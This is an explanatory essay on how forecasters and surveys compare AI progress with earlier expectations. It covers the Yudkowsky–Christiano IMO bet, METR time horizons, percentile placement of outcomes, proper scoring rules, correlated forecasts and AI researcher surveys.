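# How people judge AI progress against their earlier expectations

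## Comparing what AI does now with what was expected

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often say that it has moved faster, or slower, than they expected. Researchers say this about their own field, forecasters say it about their own predictions, and survey organisations ask experts and the public about it. The claim compares what AI systems can do now with what the speaker once expected them to do by now. Other people can check what the systems can do, with some difficulty, but the earlier expectation often exists only in the speaker's memory.

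Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued online about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, and also disagreed about what people had expected of earlier systems. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected a gradual build-up, in which the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled within one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, expected more or less ordinary growth and then an abrupt end. In the comments under the transcript, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo (the program that beat a Go champion in 2016) and GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020) had surprised people who believed in gradual change. Christiano objected that AlphaGo had not surprised him and that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had.

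Yudkowsky answered that people who say GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 were no surprise need to have said so in advance, ideally in public. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who worked on those models at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, for having done so. He worried that once people know which graph to draw, somebody can always draw a straight line through it. He had made the same complaint in the debate itself, where he predicted that after even the most sudden breakthrough "there will be some way to look over the development history, and nod wisely".

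Christiano largely agreed. He had already complained that nobody could tell who had been surprised unless both men first stated some predictions, and he had offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky liked. Six months later, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) applied the same standard to Yudkowsky, who had claimed in the same thread that events had supported his views more than those of Robin Hanson, his opponent in an earlier debate. The post dismissed this claim as opinion after the fact and compared it to that of a financial pundit who always warns of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. It argued that to earn a reputation, a forecaster must register forecasts beforehand, word them so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

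### What the judgement needs

That list describes a good forecasting record. To say that progress was "faster than I expected," a person needs only an earlier belief, a memory or record of it, a measured outcome, and a rule for comparing the belief with the outcome.

An expectation can be too vague for any outcome to contradict. In the 2021 thread, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI won a gold medal in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano asked him for a probability, since people can say "I would not be surprised" about something they give 2% and about something they give 50%. A forecast distribution removes this vagueness by assigning probabilities to all the possible values of a quantity, rather than giving only a best guess. Its median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above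 or below. (For a group of forecasters, "the median" usually means the middle answer.) A percentile marks how much of the probability lies below a given value, so someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of a score under 50 has put 50 at the 80th percentile.

When people compare AI progress with what they expected, they also tend to leave out when they expected it. If someone in 2020 expected GPT-4 to appear in 2021, its release in March 2023 meant progress was slower than they had expected in 2020, but it may have been exactly on time by what they expected a week before the release.

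People's memories of what they expected can drift towards what happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A written prediction avoids this, but its wording may not quite match the belief behind it. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra revisited predictions she had written down in January. One gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and she was ready to count the prediction as beaten. Readers then told her that the systems still could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when she wrote the prediction, so she called the result ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

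The third ingredient, the measured outcome, usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that researchers can run on one AI system after another. Most benchmarks eventually stop being useful because the leading systems all score close to 100%, and the scores no longer show which system is better. Forecasters discussing progress over several years therefore need a measure with a wider range, and two such measures come up constantly.

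METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then have an AI system try the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time the humans took. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure for the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task a system can manage. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that the system can work alone for two hours. On the tasks it completes, the system is typically several times faster than a person.

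The other measure that covers a wide range is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. It puts scores from many benchmarks (41 by Epoch AI's count) on a single scale. When several systems have been tested on the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is, and a system gains more from doing well on the hard ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. A score of 150 means nothing on its own, but gains in points can be compared with each other. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

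A forecast can be hard to check because the outcome is measured too imprecisely, or because the measure changes after the forecast is made. METR (2026) puts the historical error on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction. A measured horizon of four hours is therefore compatible with anything from two to eight hours, and someone who forecast five cannot tell whether AI fell short. METR also warned during 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. This probably improves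 the measure, but it also makes forecasts about the old one harder to check.

Finally, the rule for comparing can fail by treating unequal steps as equal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take a human rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who counted progress in doublings and extrapolated from the easier range could later see a slowdown caused by the choice of scale.

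### Four ways to state the result

Suppose that in January the best AI system scores 20% on a benchmark, and a researcher called Mara forecasts the best score at the end of December. Her median forecast is 40%, and she gives an 80% chance that the score will be below 50%. Four colleagues give median forecasts of 30%, 36%, 48% and 66%. At the end of December the best score is 50%.

Mara can compare the outcome with her forecast by direction, percentile, rank or speed. AI moved faster than she expected, since the score reached 50% and her median forecast was 40%. The outcome fell at the 80th percentile of her forecast, where a high percentile means more progress than expected. Her median missed by 10 points, and only the colleague who said 48% came closer, so she ranked second of five. Her median implied a gain of 20 points over the year and the actual gain was 30, so the pace ratio (actual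 speed divided by forecast speed) was 1.5. If the score rose steadily, it passed 40% at the end of August, eight months into the twelve-month forecast, which gives the same ratio (12/8).

All four statements are true, but a change in the details can alter one and leave the others the same. If Mara had kept the same median but put 99% of her probability below 50%, the outcome would have been at her 99th percentile, a serious surprise, while the direction, rank and pace ratio would have stayed the same. If her colleagues had forecast better, only her rank would have changed. The pace ratio also depends on the scale. Mara expected a rise from 20 to 40 and got a rise from 20 to 50, which is 50% faster when measured in points. Measured in doublings, she expected one and got about 1.3, which is 30% faster. Cotra used a pace ratio in her overall verdict on her January predictions, judging that AI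 was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her verdict covered tasks as different as playing video games and organising a wedding, so the figure is best read as an impression.

A direction is the easiest of the four to give because it needs no numbers, but it doesn't distinguish a person who was slightly off from one who was astonished. A percentile makes that distinction, but it requires a full probability distribution, which few people write down.

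In the 2021 thread, Christiano said that he understood how to compare two predictors much better than how to judge one on an absolute scale. If two out of twenty events on a list came true, he couldn't tell whether to listen more to Yudkowsky without knowing what Yudkowsky had said about the same twenty. They eventually found one question on which they differed, which was whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano set down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), giving it 8% to Yudkowsky's 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano later confirmed that he had lost the bet.

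Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano thought it would be reasonable to shift less than these figures imply, because neither of them had studied the question very carefully. The result is even weaker evidence about how fast AI is progressing. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. The medal therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

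### Who makes these judgements, and why

Forecasters such as Cotra make these comparisons to see whether they should change their next forecasts. Others make them to decide whom to believe, or to argue for what governments and AI companies should do. The four ingredients matter most in these cases, because the people arguing seldom use the same ones.

In November 2026 METR reported on how far Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares present progress with past progress, so whether it is surprising depends on what a person had expected. Someone who had expected a threefold acceleration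 should have found it disappointing.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, did not find it surprising, and was surprised that so many others did. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) He cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and he told readers who were now substantially changing their minds that they must have made a mistake earlier. Readers can compare Greenblatt's range with METR's estimate to see how far off he was, but they can't check a claim of not being surprised in the same way, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021.

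Mowshowitz also judged that events were running several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI research automates itself within a few years. The same month, Ramez Naam concluded in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that events were falling behind the same scenario. Naam looked at the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success, and found that between June and October it had grown far more slowly than the scenario implied. The two writers compared the same forecast with different outcomes, and even with different companies, since Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Their verdicts may both be correct, because nobody has yet measured the same thing at both companies. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement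 perhaps less than a year away, and he points out that society could still stop the laboratories. Naam wants forecasters to use records of how people use AI in practice instead of benchmark charts.

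## Placing an outcome at a percentile of an earlier forecast

People who write down a forecast distribution usually give only two or three numbers from it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by the end of December. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. If the longest reported horizon is 100 hours, AI will have moved faster than she expected, but someone will have to fill in the probabilities she left out to say how surprising that is.

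### From three numbers to a percentile

Write $F(y)$ for the probability that a forecaster gives to outcomes of $y$ or less. Once the outcome $y$ is in, its placement is

$$u = F(y).$$

An outcome at the forecast's median has a placement of 0.5, and one at the 90th percentile has 0.9. Statisticians call this placement the probability integral transform. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) trace it to at least 1933 in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*.

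Cotra's numbers fix $F$ at three points: 0.2 at 15 hours, 0.5 at 24 and 0.8 at 40. The rest of the curve is a choice. Time horizons grow by doubling, so a natural candidate is the lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the quantity. A single lognormal cannot usually pass through three given points, but a separate one on each side of the median can. In a standard bell curve, 80% of the probability lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the middle. The two spreads are therefore

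$$\sigma_{\text{low}} = \frac{\ln(24/15)}{0.84} \approx 0.56, \qquad \sigma_{\text{high}} = \frac{\ln(40/24)}{0.84} \approx 0.61.$$

An outcome of 100 hours lies $\ln(100/24) \approx 1.43$ above the median on the log scale. Dividing by 0.61 gives about 2.35 standard deviations. About 99% of a bell curve lies below that point, so 100 hours falls near the 99th percentile of Cotra's forecast.

The same curve implies a 77% chance of a time horizon above 16 hours and a 32% chance of one above 32 hours, although she never mentioned those thresholds. A trader on the prediction market *best metr time horizons in 2026* ran a very rough poll of about a dozen METR staff on the same thresholds, and their answers averaged 68% and 29%. Cotra's January forecast was thus close to what the people who run the measurements expected, or slightly higher.

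The 99th percentile is less reliable than these middle values because it depends on the part of the curve above 40 hours, where Cotra gave no numbers. A log-Laplace curve through the same three points has fatter tails and puts 100 hours at the 96th percentile. Epidemiologists had the same problem when they collected COVID-19 forecasts as lists of percentiles. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) reports that a smooth curve drawn through 23 stated percentiles gives a reasonable approximation within their range. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, warn of problems when outcomes fall in the tails.

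Another of Cotra's January forecasts suggests that her real tail was fatter than either curve. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, so that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. That is hard to imagine while AI systems still fail at half of all 100-hour software tasks. If Cotra would have agreed, she had put at least 10% of her probability above 100 hours, and an outcome of exactly 100 hours would fall no higher than her 90th percentile. An outcome that high would still be a surprise, but the fitted curve makes it look about ten times less likely than her automation forecast does.

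### Cotra's revision in March

In March, Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writing that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The best system in January had been Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. In February, METR tested its successor, Opus 4.6, and estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. METR's task set included 19 tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6, which usually had six attempts at each task, solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four of them every time. With ten months still to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still be failing at half of all 24-hour tasks by December. She now guessed that their time horizon would be more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

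She also reviewed how she had reached 24 hours. She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the result a little because recent progress looked faster. In the footnotes she worked out what three measured doubling times would have implied. Each calculation starts from five hours at the beginning of January.

| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Placement in Cotra's January forecast |
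|---|---|---|
| 212 days (trend from 2019 to 2025) | 16 hours | 25th percentile |
| 118 days (trend since 2024) | 43 hours | 83rd percentile |
| About 3.5 months (2025 alone) | 54 hours | 91st percentile |

Cotra said that in January she had taken the trend since 2024 quite seriously. Yet if AI had only continued that trend, the result would have been at the 83rd percentile of her forecast. She concluded that her median, and especially her 80th percentile, should have been higher from the start. She also noticed that she should have counted from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November, which would have added another month of growth to every row.

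$F$ describes the record at the end of December. New systems can raise the record before then, and it falls only if METR revises a measurement, as it did when it found an error in its model and lowered the February reading from about 14.5 hours to 12. Since $F(12) \approx 0.11$, that reading showed only that the final placement was unlikely to fall below the 11th percentile. Treating it as the final placement would imply much less progress than Cotra expected, although she had just written a post about progress exceeding her expectations.

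Assigning a percentile to a February result requires a forecast for February, which Cotra had not made. A reader can draw a path for her by assuming constant percentage growth from five hours on 1 January to 24 hours on 31 December. The path passes six hours in mid-February and reaches 12 in late July, which puts Opus 4.6 about five months ahead. This doesn't give a percentile, because the path has no range of uncertainty around it. It also somewhat exaggerates the lead, because records rise in jumps and a newly released system will often be above a smooth line. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data don't rule out that it was on the path.

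### The choice of scale

If a forecaster has given a complete distribution, an outcome falls at the same percentile on a linear scale as on a logarithmic one. Someone who puts 99% of their probability below 100 hours also puts 99% below the logarithm of 100 on a log scale. The scale matters when the distribution is incomplete and somebody has to estimate the missing parts.

Fitting bell curves to Cotra's numbers in plain hours instead of log hours produces tail probabilities that don't reflect what Cotra believed. Above the median, the standard deviation is then 19 hours, so 100 hours is four standard deviations above the median. The chance of reaching at least 100 hours drops from about one in 100 to about one in 30,000. Below the median, the fitted curve gives a chance of more than 1% that the time horizon is negative.

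Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, and neither plain percentages nor their logarithms handle that limit well. A rise from 50% to 55% and one from 94% to 99% are both five points, but the second eliminates five-sixths of the system's errors. Forecasters often use log-odds for such quantities, replacing a score $p$ with $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper limit. Near the ceiling, plain percentages can understate how surprising a score is. Suppose a forecaster's median for a benchmark is 85%, their 80th percentile is 93%, and the best system scores 98%. A bell curve in plain percentages places that score at the 91st percentile and gives a 6% chance of scores above 100%, while a bell curve in log-odds places it at the 98th percentile.

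Milestone forecasts run the other way, because an earlier date means more progress. If a forecaster's 20th percentile for some milestone is 2028 and AI reaches it in 2028, the date falls at the 20th percentile of their dates. Keeping to the convention that a high percentile means more progress than expected requires a subtraction,

$$u = 1 - F(\text{date}),$$

which gives the 80th percentile. A level forecast and a milestone forecast can express the same belief. Cotra's 20% chance of a time horizon above 40 hours at the end of December is also a 20% chance that AI will pass 40 hours by then.

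Forecasts of dates add two complications. A forecaster may give some probability to the milestone never happening, so their probabilities for all dates add up to less than 100%. Until the milestone happens, we can only put an upper limit on its percentile, and that limit falls as the years pass.

### Many forecasts from one person

One placement is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is, because even a forecaster whose probabilities are right should see an outcome at or above the 99th percentile about once in a hundred forecasts. With many placements, we can test whether the probabilities are right. If they are, about 30% of outcomes should fall at or below the 30th percentile of their forecasts, and likewise for every other percentile. A calibrated forecaster's placements should therefore be spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of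 that range.

Gneiting and colleagues credit this test to Philip Dawid in 1984 and to the economists Diebold, Gunther and Tay, who developed it in the 1990s. In their working paper *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (1997), the three economists proved that when a forecaster predicts one step ahead, knows all the earlier outcomes and gets every distribution right, the placements are evenly spread and independent of one another. They preferred histograms to formal tests because a failed test does not show what went wrong.

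The shape of a histogram of these percentiles often shows how a forecaster tends to be wrong. A U shape, with too many outcomes at the extremes, means the forecaster is too confident. A hump in the middle means the forecasts were wider than they needed to be. If the bars climb steadily towards 1, the forecaster has kept underestimating, which for AI means expecting too little progress. If the forecaster has kept overestimating AI progress, the bars fall steadily instead.

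A good forecaster needs a flat histogram, but a flat histogram is not enough. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds, in which each outcome was drawn from a bell curve whose centre changed from round to round. One forecaster knew the centre every time. A second ignored it and always issued the same broad forecast, like someone who predicts tomorrow's temperature from the records of the last century. Both had flat histograms, but the first forecaster's 90% intervals were 3.3 units wide and the second's were 4.7. Gneiting and colleagues recommended looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

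### The forecaster whom nothing surprises

Very wide forecasts are common in discussions of AI. In one online thread, a commenter wrote that AI progress had not surprised them much, and that hardly any rate of progress would. For about eight years, they had thought that artificial general intelligence might need one more breakthrough or a hundred, and that AI might take over its own development next week or next century. The commenter acknowledged that such a view does not allow good predictions.

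Vera is a hypothetical forecaster with this attitude who predicts in January 2026 what METR's time horizon will be at the end of the year. Her median is 24 hours, the same as Cotra's, but her 20th percentile is 2 hours and her 80th is 300. If AI makes no progress and the time horizon stays at five hours, the outcome falls at her 30th percentile. If it reaches 100 hours, the outcome falls at her 68th, and even 1,000 hours falls only at her 89th. Vera could say that any of these outcomes was within her expectations, but her forecast would be nearly useless to anyone planning for the end of the year.

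Scoring rules deal with this by turning a forecast and an outcome into a single number that depends on both calibration and sharpness. For a yes-or-no question, the usual one is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% always gets 0.25. When AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Christiano's 8% earned him a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% earned him 0.71.

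The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the true chance is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is lowest when $q = p$. Without the square, the score would be the distance between $q$ and the outcome, and anyone who believed in a 60% chance would do best by saying 100%.

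A second proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the Olympiad bet, the two men's log scores differ by $\ln(0.16/0.08) = \ln 2$, the logarithm of the Bayes factor in Yudkowsky's favour. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. The choice matters most to overconfident people, because the worst possible Brier score is 1, while a person who gave 0% to something that then happened gets a log score of minus infinity.

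### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

For quantities such as the time horizon, the quantile score (or pinball score) works directly on the numbers that a forecaster has stated. Let $q$ be the forecaster's value for the percentile $\tau$, written as a fraction. The penalty is

$$\tau\,(y - q) \ \text{ if } y \ge q, \qquad (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) \ \text{ if } y < q.$$

For an 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 for every hour by which the outcome exceeds the stated value and 0.2 for every hour by which it falls short. Because the penalty per hour is four times as large when the outcome is above the stated value, a forecaster does best to choose a value that outcomes exceed one time in five. The table shows the penalties, in hours, for Cotra and for Vera if the time horizon at the end of the year is 30 or 100 hours.

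| Stated value | Cotra, 30 hours | Vera, 30 hours | Cotra, 100 hours | Vera, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 3.0 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 19.6 |
| Median | 3.0 | 3.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 80th percentile | 2.0 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| Average | 2.7 | 20.9 | 34.3 | 32.5 |

If the outcome is 30 hours, Cotra's forecast is far better. If it is 100 hours, which the fitted curve places at Cotra's 99th percentile and Vera's 68th, Vera's forecast is better by less than two hours. Vera's wide range makes 100 hours less surprising, but she gets very little credit for it because a forecast that extends to 300 hours did not specifically predict 100 either.

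With a full distribution, one can take the quantile score at every percentile, average the results and double them. This gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. An equivalent way to reach it is to turn the forecast into a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold (will the time horizon be at most 10 hours, at most 11, and so on) and add up the Brier scores:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\big)^2\,dx.$$

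The term $\mathbf{1}(x \ge y)$ is 1 at thresholds the outcome did not exceed and 0 at the others. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and for someone who states a single number with certainty, it is the absolute difference between that number and the outcome. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) gives a formula for lognormal forecasts. If the outcome is 100 hours, a lognormal forecast with a median of 24 hours and a spread of 0.6, close to Cotra's, has a CRPS of 62 hours, while a forecast of exactly 24 hours scores 76. If the outcome is exactly 24 hours, the lognormal forecast still scores 3.5 hours because the forecaster was not certain.

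People who evaluate AI systems as forecasters use the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from a handful of stated percentiles. In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), each system gives seven percentiles. Each score is in its question's unit, so the paper compares systems only within a question and never averages, say, hours with dollars. Bracher and colleagues like this score because it separates the penalty for a wide forecast from the penalty for one that is too high or too low. Nearly all of Cotra's penalty at 100 hours comes from forecasting too low, while Vera's at 30 hours is nearly all due to width.

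Diebold and colleagues proved that if two forecasts are both wrong, no score can rank them in a way that suits all users. A perfect forecast is best for everyone, but someone who needs the average and someone who needs the spread may reasonably prefer different imperfect ones. Bracher and colleagues give an example with two forecasts of a number of cases. The first has a mean of 60 and is fairly wide, the second has a mean of 80 and is narrower, and the outcome is 190. The first gets the better log score because its wider tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better weighted interval score because its numbers were closer to 190, and a hospital planning for beds would have been better off with it.

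A forecast's score also depends on the scale, even when the outcome's percentile does not. Suppose one forecaster said 10 hours, another said 36, and the outcome was 20. The first was closer in hours, missing by 10 rather than 16, but the second was closer in doublings, missing by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2. The same can happen with full distributions. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows one wind speed forecast getting a better CRPS than another, but a worse one once both are converted into wind power, which grows with the cube of the speed.

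For a quantity that grows by doubling, scoring on a log scale is usually fairer. In plain hours, one year with a very high outcome can outweigh everything else in a forecaster's record. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* recommends taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the score instead makes it improper, meaning that a forecaster can improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe. In the paper's example, the true spread is 1, but claiming 0.9 gives the best expected score.

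Another participant in the thread replied to the commenter who was never surprised that, in one technical sense, such a person is surprised all the time, because they never give much probability to what actually happens. The log score measures surprise in this sense. Cotra's and Vera's forecasts are roughly lognormal curves with a median of 24 hours and spreads of 0.6 and 3 respectively. For outcomes near the median, the narrow forecast gives a probability five times as high as the wide one. The wide forecast has the better log score only if the outcome is less than about 8 hours or more than about 72, which happens about one time in 15 if the narrow forecaster is calibrated.

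### Why ten questions are not ten tests

Forecasters such as Cotra often answer ten or more questions at once. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts about AI for the end of a year, and the average placement is 0.75. If the ten were independent, this would be strong evidence that the person expects too little of AI. Placements that spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, and the average of ten independent placements has a standard deviation of only 0.09. An average of 0.75 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations above the expected 0.5.

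The answers to different questions about AI are correlated. When a company releases a much better model, its scores in mathematics, programming and most other areas tend to rise together, which is also why Epoch AI can summarise dozens of benchmarks in one index. A forecaster's errors are correlated too, because someone who assumes two doublings a year will probably use that assumption in several answers.

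If each placement has variance $s^2$ and the average correlation between pairs is $r$, the average of $n$ placements has variance

$$\frac{s^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)}{n}.$$

For independent questions it would be $s^2$ divided by their number. The correlated set is therefore worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration, this comes to 10/6.4, or about 1.6. The standard deviation of the average placement is then 0.23 instead of 0.09, and the forecaster's 0.75 lies barely more than one standard deviation from the middle. A calibrated forecaster could easily have a year like that.

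Adding questions of the same kind hardly helps. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a thousand questions provide less evidence than 1.7 independent ones. Forecasts about things with different causes, such as public opinion, add more evidence, and so do forecasts made in different years.

Even placements for separate years may not be independent. If someone forecasts both 2027 and 2028 at the end of 2026, a burst of progress in 2027 will raise both outcomes, and the two placements will tend to be high together however good the forecaster is. Diebold and colleagues' proof of independence covers only forecasts made one step ahead, after the previous outcome is known. For AI, that means writing a new forecast each December for the following year, so collecting ten placements takes a decade.

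## How surveys ask people to compare progress with expectations

Much of what is known about researchers' expectations of AI comes from surveys, which can reach thousands of people in a month. The answers depend heavily on how the organisers ask the question.

### Direction, percentile and rank

The simplest survey question is "Has AI moved faster or slower than you expected?" The answers don't show how much faster or slower, and they depend on respondents remembering what they expected. They are also hard to interpret in aggregate, because people who follow the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. After one fast year, nearly everyone may answer "faster", even in a field whose forecasts are calibrated over the long run.

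A more exact question would ask respondents at which percentile of their own earlier forecast the outcome fell. No known survey asks AI researchers either question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that AI papers constantly open by calling progress fast, but that few people say exactly how fast it was or whether anyone expected it.

Organisers can work out the percentile themselves if they collect forecasts beforehand, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. For many quantities, each person gives a 25th percentile,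 a median and a 75th percentile. One question asks what share of work hours in the United States generative AI will assist in 2030. The experts' middle answers were 9% for the 25th percentile and 18% for the median. A true figure of 12% would be lower than the typical expert expected, but not surprisingly low.

Like Cotra's three numbers, these forecasts give little information about the tails, so they can't be used to tell a mild surprise from an extreme one. They also depend on what the organisers tell people about the present. On work hours, LEAP gave respondents a current figure of 2% from an early version of an economics paper, but the later version implied about 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by expecting ninefold growth would have answered 37% if the organisers had supplied the later figure.

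Forecasters can be ranked against each other without giving probabilities. Carlini (2024) published about 30 questions on his website in *You should forecast the future of AI* and let respondents see how their answers compared with everyone else's. The top forecaster may still have been far off, and a person's rank depends on who else made forecasts. For example, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Someone who forecast 65% would be in the more optimistic half of the public but the more cautious half of the experts.

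Experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. An outcome that surprises one expert can therefore seem ordinary to another, and a headline that "experts were surprised" may be true of only half of them.

### Looking back over a career

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with a similar survey from 2016. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, then judged whether progress in that area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it.

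| Year | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that AI progress accelerated over the respondents' careers. But it's hard to tell from the answers whether progress surprised them, because a researcher who had expected an even sharper acceleration would give the same answer as one who had expected none. The length of the periods being compared also varies. In 2023, someone who had started in 2003 was comparing two decades, while someone who had started in 2019 was comparing two two-year periods. Respondents have to recall how much happened in each half, though not their old beliefs, and the second half is fresher in their minds.

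The researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues turned these estimates into forecasts by assuming a steady pace. For example, a field that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty. The median forecast was 19 years. Most of the researchers also thought progress had sped up, and if that acceleration continued, the forecasts would be earlier.

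### Asking the same question again

When a survey repeats a forecast question, people don't have to remember what they expected, because the organisers have their first answers on file. If people forecast more progress than they did before, events in between probably went faster than they expected. But most repeated surveys question a new group each time, so a change in the forecasts may instead come from differences between the groups.

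The AI Impacts surveys ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys call high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether researchers had learned something from recent progress or were following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away, a range that includes the 24 years between 2023 and 2047.

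In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed people who had first answered in 2016. They believed no one had recontacted respondents for a forecast of AI progress before. In late 2019 they wrote to all 352 and received 84 replies. After excluding unusable answers, they could match 49 people to their earlier forecasts. They asked this group about high-level machine intelligence in the same words as in 2016. They fitted a gamma curve (a lopsided bell shape that starts at zero) to each person's three answers to get a full distribution, then combined the curves by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define them.

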